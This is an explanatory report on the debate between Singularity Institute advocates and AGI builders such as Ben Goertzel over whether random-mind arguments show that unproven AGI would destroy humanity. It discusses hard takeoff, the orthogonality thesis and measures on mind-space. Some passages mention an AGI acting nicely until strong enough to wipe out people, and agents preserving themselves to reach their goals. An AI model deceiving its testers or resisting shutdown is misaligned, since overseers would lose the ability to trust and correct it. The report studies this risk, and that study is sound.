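# The AGI researchers' objection that real AI designs are not random points in the space of possible minds

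## Who was arguing, and what they meant by a space of possible minds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could learn and solve problems across most domains, as people can. Around 2010, two small groups that both expected AGI within the century disagreed about how dangerous it would be to build. Many people at the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit, held that an AGI without a proof of its safety would almost surely destroy humanity. They often argued that possible minds vary so much that one picked at random would almost certainly not care about people. Researchers who were trying to build AGI answered with what this report calls the builders' objection, which is that engineers don't pick a mind at random but choose a design, constrain it and teach it, so the share of friendly minds among all possible minds is a poor guide to the machines they will produce.

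### The Institute and the builders

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology of the organisation. Until 2006 its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it launched a programming language, Flare, to help build one, but cancelled it in 2003. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, according to Cato Unbound's author profile, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and remained at the Institute as its best-known research fellow.

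Michael Anissimov handled the Institute's advocacy from 2004 and later its media work. Anna Salamon lectured on its behalf and wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011 and began debating the Institute's critics in writing. On 30 January 2013 the Institute announced its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Ben Goertzel was the best known of the builders. He ran the AI company Novamente, started the open-source AGI project OpenCog, and chaired the programme committee of the first AGI conference in 2008, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from about that time. Pei Wang of Temple University edited the field's journal and had his own system, NARS. Richard Loosemore taught at Wells College in New York State. Mark Waser wanted researchers to build a machine "self" that could improve itself, while most of them were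 pursuing problem-solving power.

Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, fits the group less well. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he took the technical problem of safe goals seriously and was writing a paper on it. But he was more worried about an AI that fully understood what its rich and powerful owners wanted and dominated everyone else for their benefit.

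### A shared history

The two groups knew each other well. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, in New York to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel recalls in his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed him Flare, the programming language he was developing to build an AGI himself. Goertzel later included a chapter by Yudkowsky in the edited book *Artificial General Intelligence*.

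In January 2008 the Institute began paying for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer on OpenCog. The front page of OpenCog's wiki, *The Open Cognition Project*, listed the Institute as a founding sponsor and major funder alongside Novamente. Goertzel also held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, but in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The Institute's interest in the project faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as leader in 2009, and Goertzel gave up the title but remained an adviser.

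His accounts disagree slightly about when he held the job. The 2025 essay puts it in the "early aughts". The 2010 post links it to the OpenCog funding, and the chronology lists him in the job from 2007 to 2010. The later dates are much more likely, because he wrote the 2010 post when the events were recent.

They also agreed on a good deal. Muehlhauser opened his dialogues in 2012 with a list of common ground, and Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard all accepted it, though Wang said his agreement depended on what was meant by AGI. The list included the claims that AGI was likely this century, that it could threaten human existence or be the best thing ever to happen to us, and that a good result would take careful effort. The builders took the subject seriously but objected to one inference, that without a proof of safety, disaster was nearly certain.

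Wang's proviso mattered because he and Muehlhauser defined intelligence differently. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang explained that by AGI he meant computer systems that follow roughly the same principles as the human mind. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient, since a real thinker never has all the facts, or the time and memory to work everything out. Muehlhauser and Salamon defined it as any capacity to use resources efficiently to bring about what the agent prefers. Muehlhauser pointed out that this definition included Wang's systems as a special case. Wang replied that such a broad notion might cover too many different approaches to support any useful conclusion. Goertzel was closer to the Institute on this point, since he defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments.

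### The map of possible minds

Yudkowsky had made a point quite like Wang's four years earlier, in a June 2008 blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. The post explains why he would not answer the question of what artificial intelligences will be like. He called it a trick question, because "AI" does not pick out a natural class in the way that "human" does. Humans share one brain architecture, while "AI" is more like a word for everything that isn't a duck. Two AI designs, he wrote, might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share some very old molecular machinery.

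He then asked readers to imagine a map. From the inside outwards it has these regions:

- **Humans** are a tiny dot. A species that reproduces sexually cannot vary very much from one member to the next.
- **Transhuman minds** fill an ellipse around the dot. They might be far cleverer than we are, but we would still recognise them as people.
- **Posthuman minds** fill a wider volume, which takes in everything a transhuman might grow up into.
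- **Minds in general** fill the rest of the sphere, including artificial intelligences too odd to count even as posthuman.
- **Optimisation processes** surround the whole sphere. An optimisation process is anything that searches out effective solutions, whether or not it thinks. Natural selection belongs out here: it designs wings and eyes, and nobody would call it a mind.

The dot is the hardest part to take in, because the differences between people look large to us. LessWrong, the community site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, gives the example of a stranger at a bus stop. Before she says anything, you can be nearly sure that she feels happiness and anger, sees and hears, and speaks a language. Evolution gave people those features in a particular ancestral setting, and we have no reason to expect them in a random alien or AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012)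 makes the same point by comparing the political theorist Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, yet their brains would look almost identical side by side.

One reader, Phil Goetz, objected in a comment on the post that a shared component is a bad measure of likeness. Every English document contains the word "the", but that does not make *Hamlet* closer to an English restaurant menu than an English novel is to a Russian one. Goetz granted that the space of possible minds is very large, but he disputed the petunia comparison. His objection is fair, because how far apart two minds are depends on whether one compares their parts, their workings or their behaviour, and Yudkowsky did not choose between these.

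The nearest thing to mathematics in the post is a count. Take only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly two to the power of a trillion such specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. Any claim of the form "all minds do X" then has that many chances to be false, since one exception is enough to sink it. Any claim of the form "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true. (Chances are not guarantees. There are infinitely many even numbers above two, and not one of them is prime. Yudkowsky allowed for this by speaking of "almost any" logically consistent property.)

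Yudkowsky concluded that one should not claim that all minds in the space do something, or that none do. People who think they know what any mind must do have usually imagined themselves in its place. He recommended asking instead what a particular mind's structure would cause it to do.

The count covers designs that could exist, so we can't infer from it how likely an AI that someone actually builds is to be friendly. That would require a further premise about which designs people will produce and how often, which the post does not supply. The random-mind argument uses the same space of possible minds but needs that extra premise. Yudkowsky's advice even suits the builders rather well, since a researcher who describes his own architecture and asks how it would behave is doing what the post recommends.

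### Terms both sides used

*Friendly AI* was the Institute's name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, and ideally shown to be so in advance. A courteous machine with badly chosen goals would not be Friendly. Muehlhauser and Salamon described a Friendly AI as one with "a stable, desirable utility function". A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, which the machine tries to maximize.

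A *hard takeoff* is a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at designing the next one, so the next one takes less time.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means to another goal. Muehlhauser gave Wang the example of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to play through the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes. It would want electricity only as a means to finish the game. Wang doubted that a learning machine's goals would stay organized this way, because he thought the goals it actively pursues keep changing with its experience.

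The *orthogonality thesis*, as Bostrom defines it, is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A gifted accountant, for example, can work for a hospital or a smuggling ring with equal skill. Bostrom's own examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked, including one that respects humans.

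The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised *AIXI*, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones that fit what it has observed, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. In a December blog post, Goertzel (2010) summed up Hutter's result as a proof that AIXI is an optimal approach to intelligence assuming massive computing resources, an assumption he called unrealistic.

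The two sides disagreed about what such a model is good for. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser accepted that no machine will use the method in practice but valued it as an ideal that real machines can approximate. Wang denied that AIXI is intelligent, because it never has to cope with too little knowledge or time. Yudkowsky was also critical of AIXI. In the 2008 post, he suggested that it might belong outside the region of minds because, despite its power, it could not recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked him in the comments for a proof and said he would treat the remark as an opinion until he saw one.

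### The exchange in order

- **June 2008.** Yudkowsky publishes the map of possible minds.
- **29 October 2010.** Goertzel rejects what he names the Institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.
- **January to April 2012.** Muehlhauser debates the builders in writing. The exchange with Goertzel opens on 13 January and resumes on 11 April in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012); those with Wang and Hibbard both take place in April.
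- **2014.** Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a symposium paper, argues that the disaster scenarios all assume one class of AI design, built on formal logic, and that other designs need not share its faults.
- **2025.** Goertzel restates the objection in reply to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: the AGIs that people build will be "mind children", and nobody will have drawn them at random.

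## Goertzel's 2010 rejection of the "Scary Idea"

### The comments that provoked it

Goertzel wrote his post of 29 October 2010 because readers of his blog had started telling him that they hoped his work would fail. Shortly before, in *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) had said that he needed 33 people and about $5 million a year for five years to turn OpenCog into an "AGI toddler", an early system with something like a small child's general intelligence. One anonymous reader was glad that he didn't have the money, arguing that nobody had solved the Friendly AI problem and that his work would only bring the end of the world closer. A second comment was a warning that the first AGI had to be exactly right or the future was lost.

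A commenter called nick012000 argued that even if Goertzel were 99.9% sure that his system was safe, the remaining 0.1% risk to six billion people would amount to six million expected deaths, so going ahead would be the moral equivalent of the Holocaust. Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, answered that about 50 million people die every year anyway, and that by the same calculation an AI that prevented half of those deaths would save far more lives than the expected loss. Neither calculation is much help in deciding what to do, because the first leaves out the benefits of AGI, the second assumes that they arrive, and neither allows for the possibility that a few more years of safety work would improve the odds.

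Goertzel was more annoyed that the claim kept changing. He complained that people began by saying disaster was nearly certain, but when he asked for the argument, they ended by saying he couldn't be sure it wouldn't happen. He agreed that he couldn't be sure. But genetics research might also help somebody make a terrible weapon one day, and few people conclude that geneticists are committing mass murder.

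### The claim and its four premises

In the October post, Goertzel stated the Scary Idea as the claim that, without a provably safe design, progress toward advanced AGI is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He thought AGI could wipe out humanity, as could nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI, and disputed only the probability. The word "involuntary" excludes people who choose to leave ordinary humanity behind. Goertzel hoped to become a transhuman himself, but he wanted people who preferred to stay human to be able to.

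He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he said, and had found no clear logical argument for the idea. So he put one together from conversations and online material, stressing that the wording was his own:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values would be likely to drift quickly into having little or no respect for ours.
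3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

The argument depends mostly on its claims about takeoff. Random minds and fragile values are offered as reasons to expect a takeoff to end badly.

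Goertzel said that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises. Even then, it does not establish the Scary Idea. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard takeoff is 70% likely and that 90% of unproven takeoffs end in disaster. The chance of disaster by this route is then 63%, which is appalling but not the near certainty that the commenters asserted. A near-certain disaster would require either a nearly certain hard takeoff or a separate argument that slow development also ends badly, and the reconstruction contains neither.

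In the October post, Goertzel disagreed mainly with three of the four premises. He called the other, the claim about **random minds**, "reasonably plausible", though he wasn't convinced. He thought a very broad intelligence might come with a sense of connection to the universe that would stop it from squashing other minds, but he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. He did not argue there that nobody builds a random mind, though he had made that reply under his earlier post and repeated it with some heat in 2012.

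On **fragile value**, he thought that human value was fairly robust, since it has changed over time, already takes several forms and will keep changing along with technology. He had argued in the earlier comments that human values organize themselves, so that if something destroys part of the system, the rest will grow something related, though not necessarily identical, in its place. That may well be true of values held by people, but it is weaker evidence about an incomplete copy of those values in a machine, which might lack whatever allows people to regrow the missing part. He had a stronger point about how the opposing argument had been presented. A commenter had referred him to Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, and Goertzel pointed out that Yudkowsky states the claim there and then explains that summarizing the full defence would take more than a day.

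Goertzel thought a **hard takeoff** was possible but could not put odds on it. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had plainly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. His later writing makes it clearer that he was not sceptical about runaway self-improvement itself, only about it arriving without warning. A comment that appears to be his, on the LessWrong post *What I would like the SIAI to publish* of 1 November, calls a hard takeoff "extremely likely" once an AGI matches a smart human computer scientist, unless somebody has given it goals that work against one. The commenter admits to having no compelling argument for this. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article that IEET published in March 2011 and that Goertzel counts among his own, says an AGI smart enough to understand its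 own design is an absolute prerequisite for an explosion.

Goertzel said that he had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff without proof of safety was to end badly, which is a weaker claim than saying that the danger is small. The probability would depend on features of the AGI that nobody could yet identify, and he expected researchers to discover them by experimenting with early systems over the following years and decades.

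### Whether anyone could prove an AGI safe

Goertzel also doubted that the Institute was asking for something possible. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, so a "provably" safe AGI is one whose safety follows from assumptions that somebody finds reasonable. He complained that it was rarely clear whether "somebody" meant the great majority of scientists or the Institute.

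Goertzel also pointed out that proofs about computation concern abstract machines, that real machines obey physics, and that physicists revise their theories. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us. These doubts are not very troubling, because they apply equally to the calculations for a bridge, which nobody considers worthless.

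One of his two better points was that designers can't prove a system will always pursue some goal G until they have written G down exactly, and nobody knows how to do that for "safety" or "Friendliness". He argued that people understand their own values mostly through practice, empathy and remembered episodes, and can put only a little of this into words. If G were badly chosen, even a flawless proof would guarantee only that the machine reliably does the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had suggested a solution, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel called it "incredibly infeasible". He thought an AGI would best learn human values by dealing with people in real life, though he conceded that the result would be hard to guarantee that way too.

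Goertzel's other good point was his strong doubt that anyone, even given an exact G, could prove in advance that an AGI would never stray far from it. He made an exception for designs, such as his own GOLEM, that need far more computing power than anyone could supply. From neuroscience and his own design work, he strongly suspected that a highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be unpredictable to some degree.

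If Goertzel was right to doubt that such a proof was possible, no builder could meet the Institute's condition. But that would not make an unproven AGI any safer. A reader who accepted both the Scary Idea and Goertzel's doubts about proof would have to conclude that nobody should build advanced AGI, so Goertzel still needed his separate reasons for rejecting the Scary Idea. Two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) repeated that a guarantee seemed unlikely, but denied that the only choices left were holding AGI back or plunging recklessly into the unknown.

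### Toddlers first, theory afterwards

Goertzel's alternative had four steps. Researchers would build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study how these systems behave ethically as well as how they think. They would use the experiments to work toward a solid theory of intelligence and ethics. Then humanity would decide together what to do next, which might mean building a superhuman AI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and stop AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

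Goertzel explained his reasoning in an exchange under the earlier post, where nick012000 had argued that AGI deserves the same caution as bridges, which engineers design for the worst case of constant heavy traffic. Goertzel replied that engineers can do this because they have theories of materials and forces, which a large community developed by building and testing things as well as thinking. There was no such theory of Friendly AI, and he didn't believe that a few gifted people would produce one just by thinking. He added that he would not advocate launching a superhuman AGI without a much better theory than anyone then had.

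This is a sensible account of how engineering knowledge grows, but it works only if the early failures are survivable. Goertzel knew the objection that a toddler-level AGI might unexpectedly become superhuman before anyone noticed. He called this "fantastically unlikely" and said it seemed plausible only to people who weren't working on practical AGI systems. One commenter under the LessWrong post replied that people who work on AGI see the difficulties up close, so they picture something like the Manhattan Project, with plenty of money and staff to devote to safety. An outsider, the commenter said, may instead picture a couple of people with the right insight succeeding first, as the Wright brothers did. Other commenters replied that first prototypes usually accomplish little and often need decades of further work before they matter much. Goertzel seems to be right on the narrow question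 of whether a toddler-level AGI would undergo an intelligence explosion, because he held that this requires an AGI to understand its own design, which a toddler does not.

The possibility that an AGI would hide its intentions is harder for Goertzel to dismiss. One of the anonymous commenters warned that even in a slow takeoff an AGI "may act nicely" until it was powerful enough to wipe us out. In that case, years of experiments would yield reassuring but meaningless results. Goertzel's reply to this commenter discussed random minds and fragile values but not this point. His plan depends on learning from weak systems how strong ones will behave, and his own view that intelligent systems must be somewhat unpredictable makes the problem worse.

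For the last step of the plan, Goertzel listed a pause among humanity's choices, but near the end of the same post he wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily: "It's just not happening." If he was right, somebody would take the next step even if the experiments showed it was too dangerous.

He came close to saying this himself when he listed the risks he did accept. He was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff. He also feared that such people might hurriedly build a superhuman AGI from an early system, and that it would then do bad things of its own accord. He insisted that these dangers were different from the Scary Idea and not so different from the risks of other advanced technologies. Misuse of early AGIs is a different danger, but the hastily built superhuman AGI is very nearly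 the disaster the Institute feared. The only difference is that careless people cause it, whereas the Institute's supporters feared that careful people would too.

Goertzel weighed all this against the harm of delaying AGI. He wrote that people die every day, that other dangerous technologies were already coming, and that humanity might not manage them without help from AGI. He offered the slogan "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!" in reply to nick012000.

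### Hanson's partial agreement

Goertzel had named the economist Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the Institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Within days Hanson replied in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, on Overcoming Bias. He too doubted the story in which one unnoticed machine in a basement takes over the world within a month. Even if that happened, he thought its creators would have only a remote chance of constraining it much through a provably friendly design, and even less chance if they were a small team working in secret.

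Hanson's own forecast supported Goertzel less than this suggests. He thought it likely that the world economy would speed up greatly and suddenly, with machines making up most future intelligence. He also thought it inevitable that uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would produce creatures with values different from ours and behavior we dislike. In that sense, he wrote, he saw "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI as likely". He saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon, because the attempt might require a world government, which he considered the worse risk. He also thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to drift from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'.

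Hanson agreed with Goertzel about proofs and basements, and about letting values change, but unlike Goertzel he did not expect careful builders to have much say in how those values changed.

Bostrom's position was less clear. Readers of the LessWrong post asked for a source, and one recalled that Bostrom put the risk of an existential disaster at around 20% if people developed AI by 2100. If that reader remembered correctly, Bostrom rejected the Scary Idea but still held a view that would justify a great deal of caution.

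### The demand for a written argument

*What I would like the SIAI to publish* turned Goertzel's complaint into a specific request for a paper. It asked the Institute, or anyone else who was convinced, to state mathematically how they had come to make Friendly AI their top priority. The paper should compare AI with other threats to human existence, weigh the harm that slowing research might do, and explain why most AI scientists disagreed. When a commenter objected that there was no data for calculating such probabilities, the author replied that the request was only for a formula with variables, so that sceptics could put in their own numbers and see the result.

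In a signed comment, Goertzel welcomed the idea and predicted that the probability of the conclusion would be spread over a very wide range, because so little was known about the premises. The exercise would therefore support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency about AGI. This comment describes what his post had achieved more fairly than the post itself does. He had shown that people were asserting a near certainty without a published argument for it, but the lack of an argument is not evidence that the conclusion is false. Another commenter agreed with him and asked a more useful question, which neither side had answered in writing: if Goertzel's design turned out, to nearly everyone's surprise, to be close to producing an AGI toddler, would that raise or lower the chance that things go well for the world in the long run?

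After the October post, Michael Anissimov told Goertzel that he would write up a systematic, rigorous argument for the Scary Idea. Goertzel complained in his dialogue with Muehlhauser that it had not appeared by March 2012. He also described a guest lecture that Anna Salamon gave in 2010 to a class he was teaching with his father at Rutgers University. He said she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was "ALMOST SURE to destroy humanity", defended this with the random-mind argument, and then argued only that it was better to be safe than sorry. In comments from October 2010, he had described her point as "less exaggerated and more reasonable" than the claim that the first AGI must be exactly right. This earlier account may be the better guide to what she said, since he wrote it only months after the lecture.

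Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things publicly: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition. The argument did not have to be mathematical, but he wanted it to meet the standard of a recent paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued carefully, if rather drily, that a technological singularity was plausible. He suspected that the Institute's researchers would find huge holes in their argument if they tried to write it out, and that they might already know this.

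Muehlhauser replied on 11 March 2012 with something close to the third option. He wrote that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the Institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction", and that this frustrated him too. He and Salamon had already written a paper on the basics, which Goertzel mostly agreed with because it claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything we value. Muehlhauser promised to try to formalize the stronger case and then write up the argument for "whatever I end up believing".

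The head of the organisation thus conceded that the argument was unwritten, but he still thought the danger was serious. Later that month Kaj Sotala posted an attempt at the missing argument. *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* accepts Goertzel's complaint as valid and targets the kind of human-like, carefully raised machine that Goertzel wanted to build.

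## Random minds and minds that someone would build

Sotala accepted the complaint that the Institute's advocates kept answering Goertzel with an argument about random minds, as he said Salamon had done in her Rutgers lecture.

### The Rutgers exchange

The class met online on Monday and Wednesday evenings. IEET's 2010 announcement, *Ben Goertzel offering accredited summer course on The Singularity through Rutgers University*, still described Goertzel as the Singularity Institute's Director of Applied Research, so he and his guest were nominally colleagues.

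In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel gave his own side of the exchange with Salamon. When Salamon said that a mind picked at random from "mind space" has effectively no chance of being Friendly, Goertzel replied that this was irrelevant, "because nobody is advocating building a random mind". He and others wanted to build a mind with goals that looked Friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, but more rational than people in choosing its actions. They would then raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. In his account, Salamon then argued instead for caution because the risk wasn't zero.

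Goertzel said he was paraphrasing and that readers could look up her exact words in the recorded session. But IEET had promised to keep the recordings available only for the semester, and unless somebody finds one, his is the only account. He added that he'd had much the same argument with Michael Anissimov and another advocate, Tom McCabe, and years earlier with Yudkowsky and two of the Institute's leaders.

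Salamon's appeal to caution doesn't depend on treating AI designs as random minds. A 1% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of care, but someone who puts the risk at 1% doesn't think disaster is almost certain.

### Premise by premise

The random-mind argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The space of possible minds is vast, and almost none of the minds in it care about human beings.
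2. Unless its builders can prove that it is Friendly, an AGI is as good as a random draw from that space.
3. So an AGI without such a proof will almost certainly not care about human beings.

Goertzel more or less grants that friendly minds are rare. He denies that building an AGI is anything like a random draw. His objection, spelled out in the same way, is longer:

1. The chance that an AGI will be friendly depends on which designs people build, however common or rare those designs are among all possible minds.
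2. Builders will choose a human-like architecture, give it goals that look friendly, and teach it among people.
3. An AGI made in this way is much more likely to be friendly than a random mind.
4. So the rarity of friendly minds is no reason to think that an AGI will almost surely destroy humanity.

This is a good answer to Salamon's argument as he reports it, but it doesn't show that his own project would be safe. A designed mind could be "much more likely" to be friendly than a random one and still be very unlikely to be friendly. If one random mind in a billion were friendly, a design that was a million times more likely to be friendly would have a one in a thousand chance.

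The objection doesn't fully answer one version of the random-mind argument. In an October 2010 post, which IEET reprinted, Goertzel reconstructed the argument that a hard takeoff will probably produce a superhuman AGI whose architecture comes from the great majority that don't suit human values. In this version, people choose the first design but the AGI chooses its successors, so the randomness enters while it is improving itself. Replying that people don't build random minds does little to answer this argument, because people wouldn't have designed the AGI that results.

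This version is weak because it needs a reason why self-improvement should scatter an AGI's goals. But Muehlhauser, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, told Goertzel that a superintelligence was unlikely to change its own utility function. If he was right, an AGI that started with good goals would keep them. Goertzel thought that the goals of real systems might drift, because running everything by explicit goals takes too much computing power, but he expected them to drift away from stupid goals. The Institute's supporters would do better to argue that the first goals will be slightly wrong and that the AGI will preserve the error, though that argument concerns human mistakes rather than random minds.

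### The chance of a friendly AI as a sum

The disagreement is easier to see as a formula. Sort the possible designs into kinds, and call an AI friendly if it respects people enough for humanity to survive and do well. Then:

P(friendly) = the sum, over all kinds of design, of P(people build that kind) × P(an AI of that kind is friendly)

The random-mind argument assumes that the probability of building each kind of mind equals that kind's share of the space of possible minds. The probability of building a friendly mind is then the share of possible minds that are friendly, which is close to zero. AGI researchers say that the probability of building each kind should instead reflect what engineers will do.

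Suppose there is a 90% chance that people build a human-like AI and teach it, and that no other design is ever friendly. If a human-like, taught AI has a 70% chance of being friendly, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If it has a 5% chance, the overall chance is 4.5%. A builder and a pessimist could therefore agree about what people will build and still differ this much about whether it will be friendly. The objection shows that the chance of human-like, taught designs being friendly matters, but estimating that chance requires evidence about architecture and teaching.

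The pessimist also has to prove a strong claim. If "almost sure to destroy humanity" means a 99% chance, the sum can be at most 1%, and with the same weights the taught designs must be friendly at most about 1.1% of the time. Sotala's *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* argues for "a very large chance" of an unfriendly mind even with a human-like design and a caring upbringing, which is a weaker claim but still alarming.

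In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel accepted that a random mind would probably not care about humans, but said that choosing one would be "a very bizarre and difficult thing to do". He argued that people will instead create minds from a "very biased distribution", starting them off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He conceded that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction.

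The distribution is surely biased, but it may not be biased towards what Goertzel wants. An AGI that served only its owners would still serve "at least some humans". In the same essay, he criticises systems that pursue narrow rewards, such as a company's profit or an army's success, and says his Hyperon system is meant to be different. He also says AGI's effect will depend on who owns it and what they first use it for. Other people will make most of these choices, so he can't give his favourite designs 90% of the weight just because he thinks they are better.

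The formula describes a single AI, and there will probably be several. If ten independent projects each have a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To raise that to 90%, each project would need about a 99% chance of being safe. If the ten projects copied one method, they might all succeed or fail together, and the figure would then stay near 90%. A single failure might also be survivable if the other nine systems could contain it. Goertzel thinks AGI will be safer if thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it, much as open-source software can be safer because many people work on it. This is plausible for one system with many overseers, but with many separate systems there would also be more chances for one to go wrong.

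### What "most minds" means

It is harder than it looks to say whether "most" minds are unfriendly. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treated every mind as a computer program. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a whole number, so in principle one could list every mind by counting upwards and discarding the numbers that don't encode one. The list never ends, because one can copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the copy's favourite number to N+1, and repeat.

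The same trick works on a friendly mind, so if there is one friendly mind, there are infinitely many. There are also infinitely many unfriendly ones, and neither group outnumbers the other in the way that 90 outnumbers 10. It is also impossible for every mind on an endless list to have the same chance of being picked, because the chances must add up to 100%. They would add up to more than that if each chance were above zero, and to zero if each were zero.

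A claim about "most" minds therefore needs a measure, a rule that gives each part of the space a weight. Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits makes the number of minds finite, so each can be given an equal chance, but the proportions then depend on the language the minds are written in. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Nora Belrose asked people to stop calling mind-space "enormously broad" unless they could explain how they had put a measure on it that wasn't totally arbitrary.

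Giving equal chances to every piece of code also strongly favours simple behaviour, so a typical random program is harmless, which the random-mind argument doesn't account for. A software developer who commented on *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* in 2012 pointed out that random code almost always crashes. Discarding the crashes leaves mostly simple infinite loops. Discarding those too leaves simple loops that count or do something similar, and a great many different programs behave identically because most of their code does nothing.

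A supporter of the argument can restrict it to minds that work and can improve themselves, but that changes the proportions by an unknown amount. The developer invented a "Greenpeace by default" argument, which showed how easy it is to abuse this freedom. He suggested that the simplest goal that lets a mind improve itself without destroying itself might be a broad rule against harm, and that such a rule might cover all life. The resulting AI would protect nature and, if necessary, kill the crew of a whaling ship. He called both this story and the Scary Idea baseless speculation.

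Another commenter answered that an agent with nearly any goal has a reason to preserve itself, since it can't reach the goal if it no longer exists, but no comparable reason to preserve all life. This argument, which doesn't require counting minds, is better than the developer's because it explains how a danger could arise.

The May 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to show that several measures can look equally fair but give different answers. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge. The problem is to find how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

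- If you pick its two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick its midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the post's author argues that questions about a "random" AI goal have the same problem.

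A commenter objected that even if there is no single correct measure on goals, friendly goals will have a tiny share under almost any measure unless someone builds in a lot of specific information about what people want. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, but the commenter seems to be right about any measure that takes no account of human beings. The builders' best reply is that the engineers, the teachers and the material they use all put a great deal of information about people into the machine. Counting can't settle whether that information is sufficient and of the right sort.

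### Sampling or a warning

It is more sensible to read the Institute's argument as saying that friendliness is a small target, which people won't hit without aiming, than as assuming that programmers would choose a mind at random. The proportion of possible minds that are friendly then indicates how accurate the aim has to be. If one mind in 2 to the power of 100 were friendly, a builder would need to make the equivalent of 100 correct yes-or-no choices to arrive at one. Choosing a human-like architecture might settle many of these choices, and teaching the AI might settle more.

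Read this way, the argument is a warning against assuming that kindness, or any other human trait, comes automatically with intelligence. Yudkowsky gives this kind of warning in his 2008 post about the map of possible minds. Goertzel could accept it without changing his plans, since he was proposing to aim for a particular kind of mind. But the warning doesn't support "almost sure", because it leaves open how well builders can produce the kind of mind they aim for.

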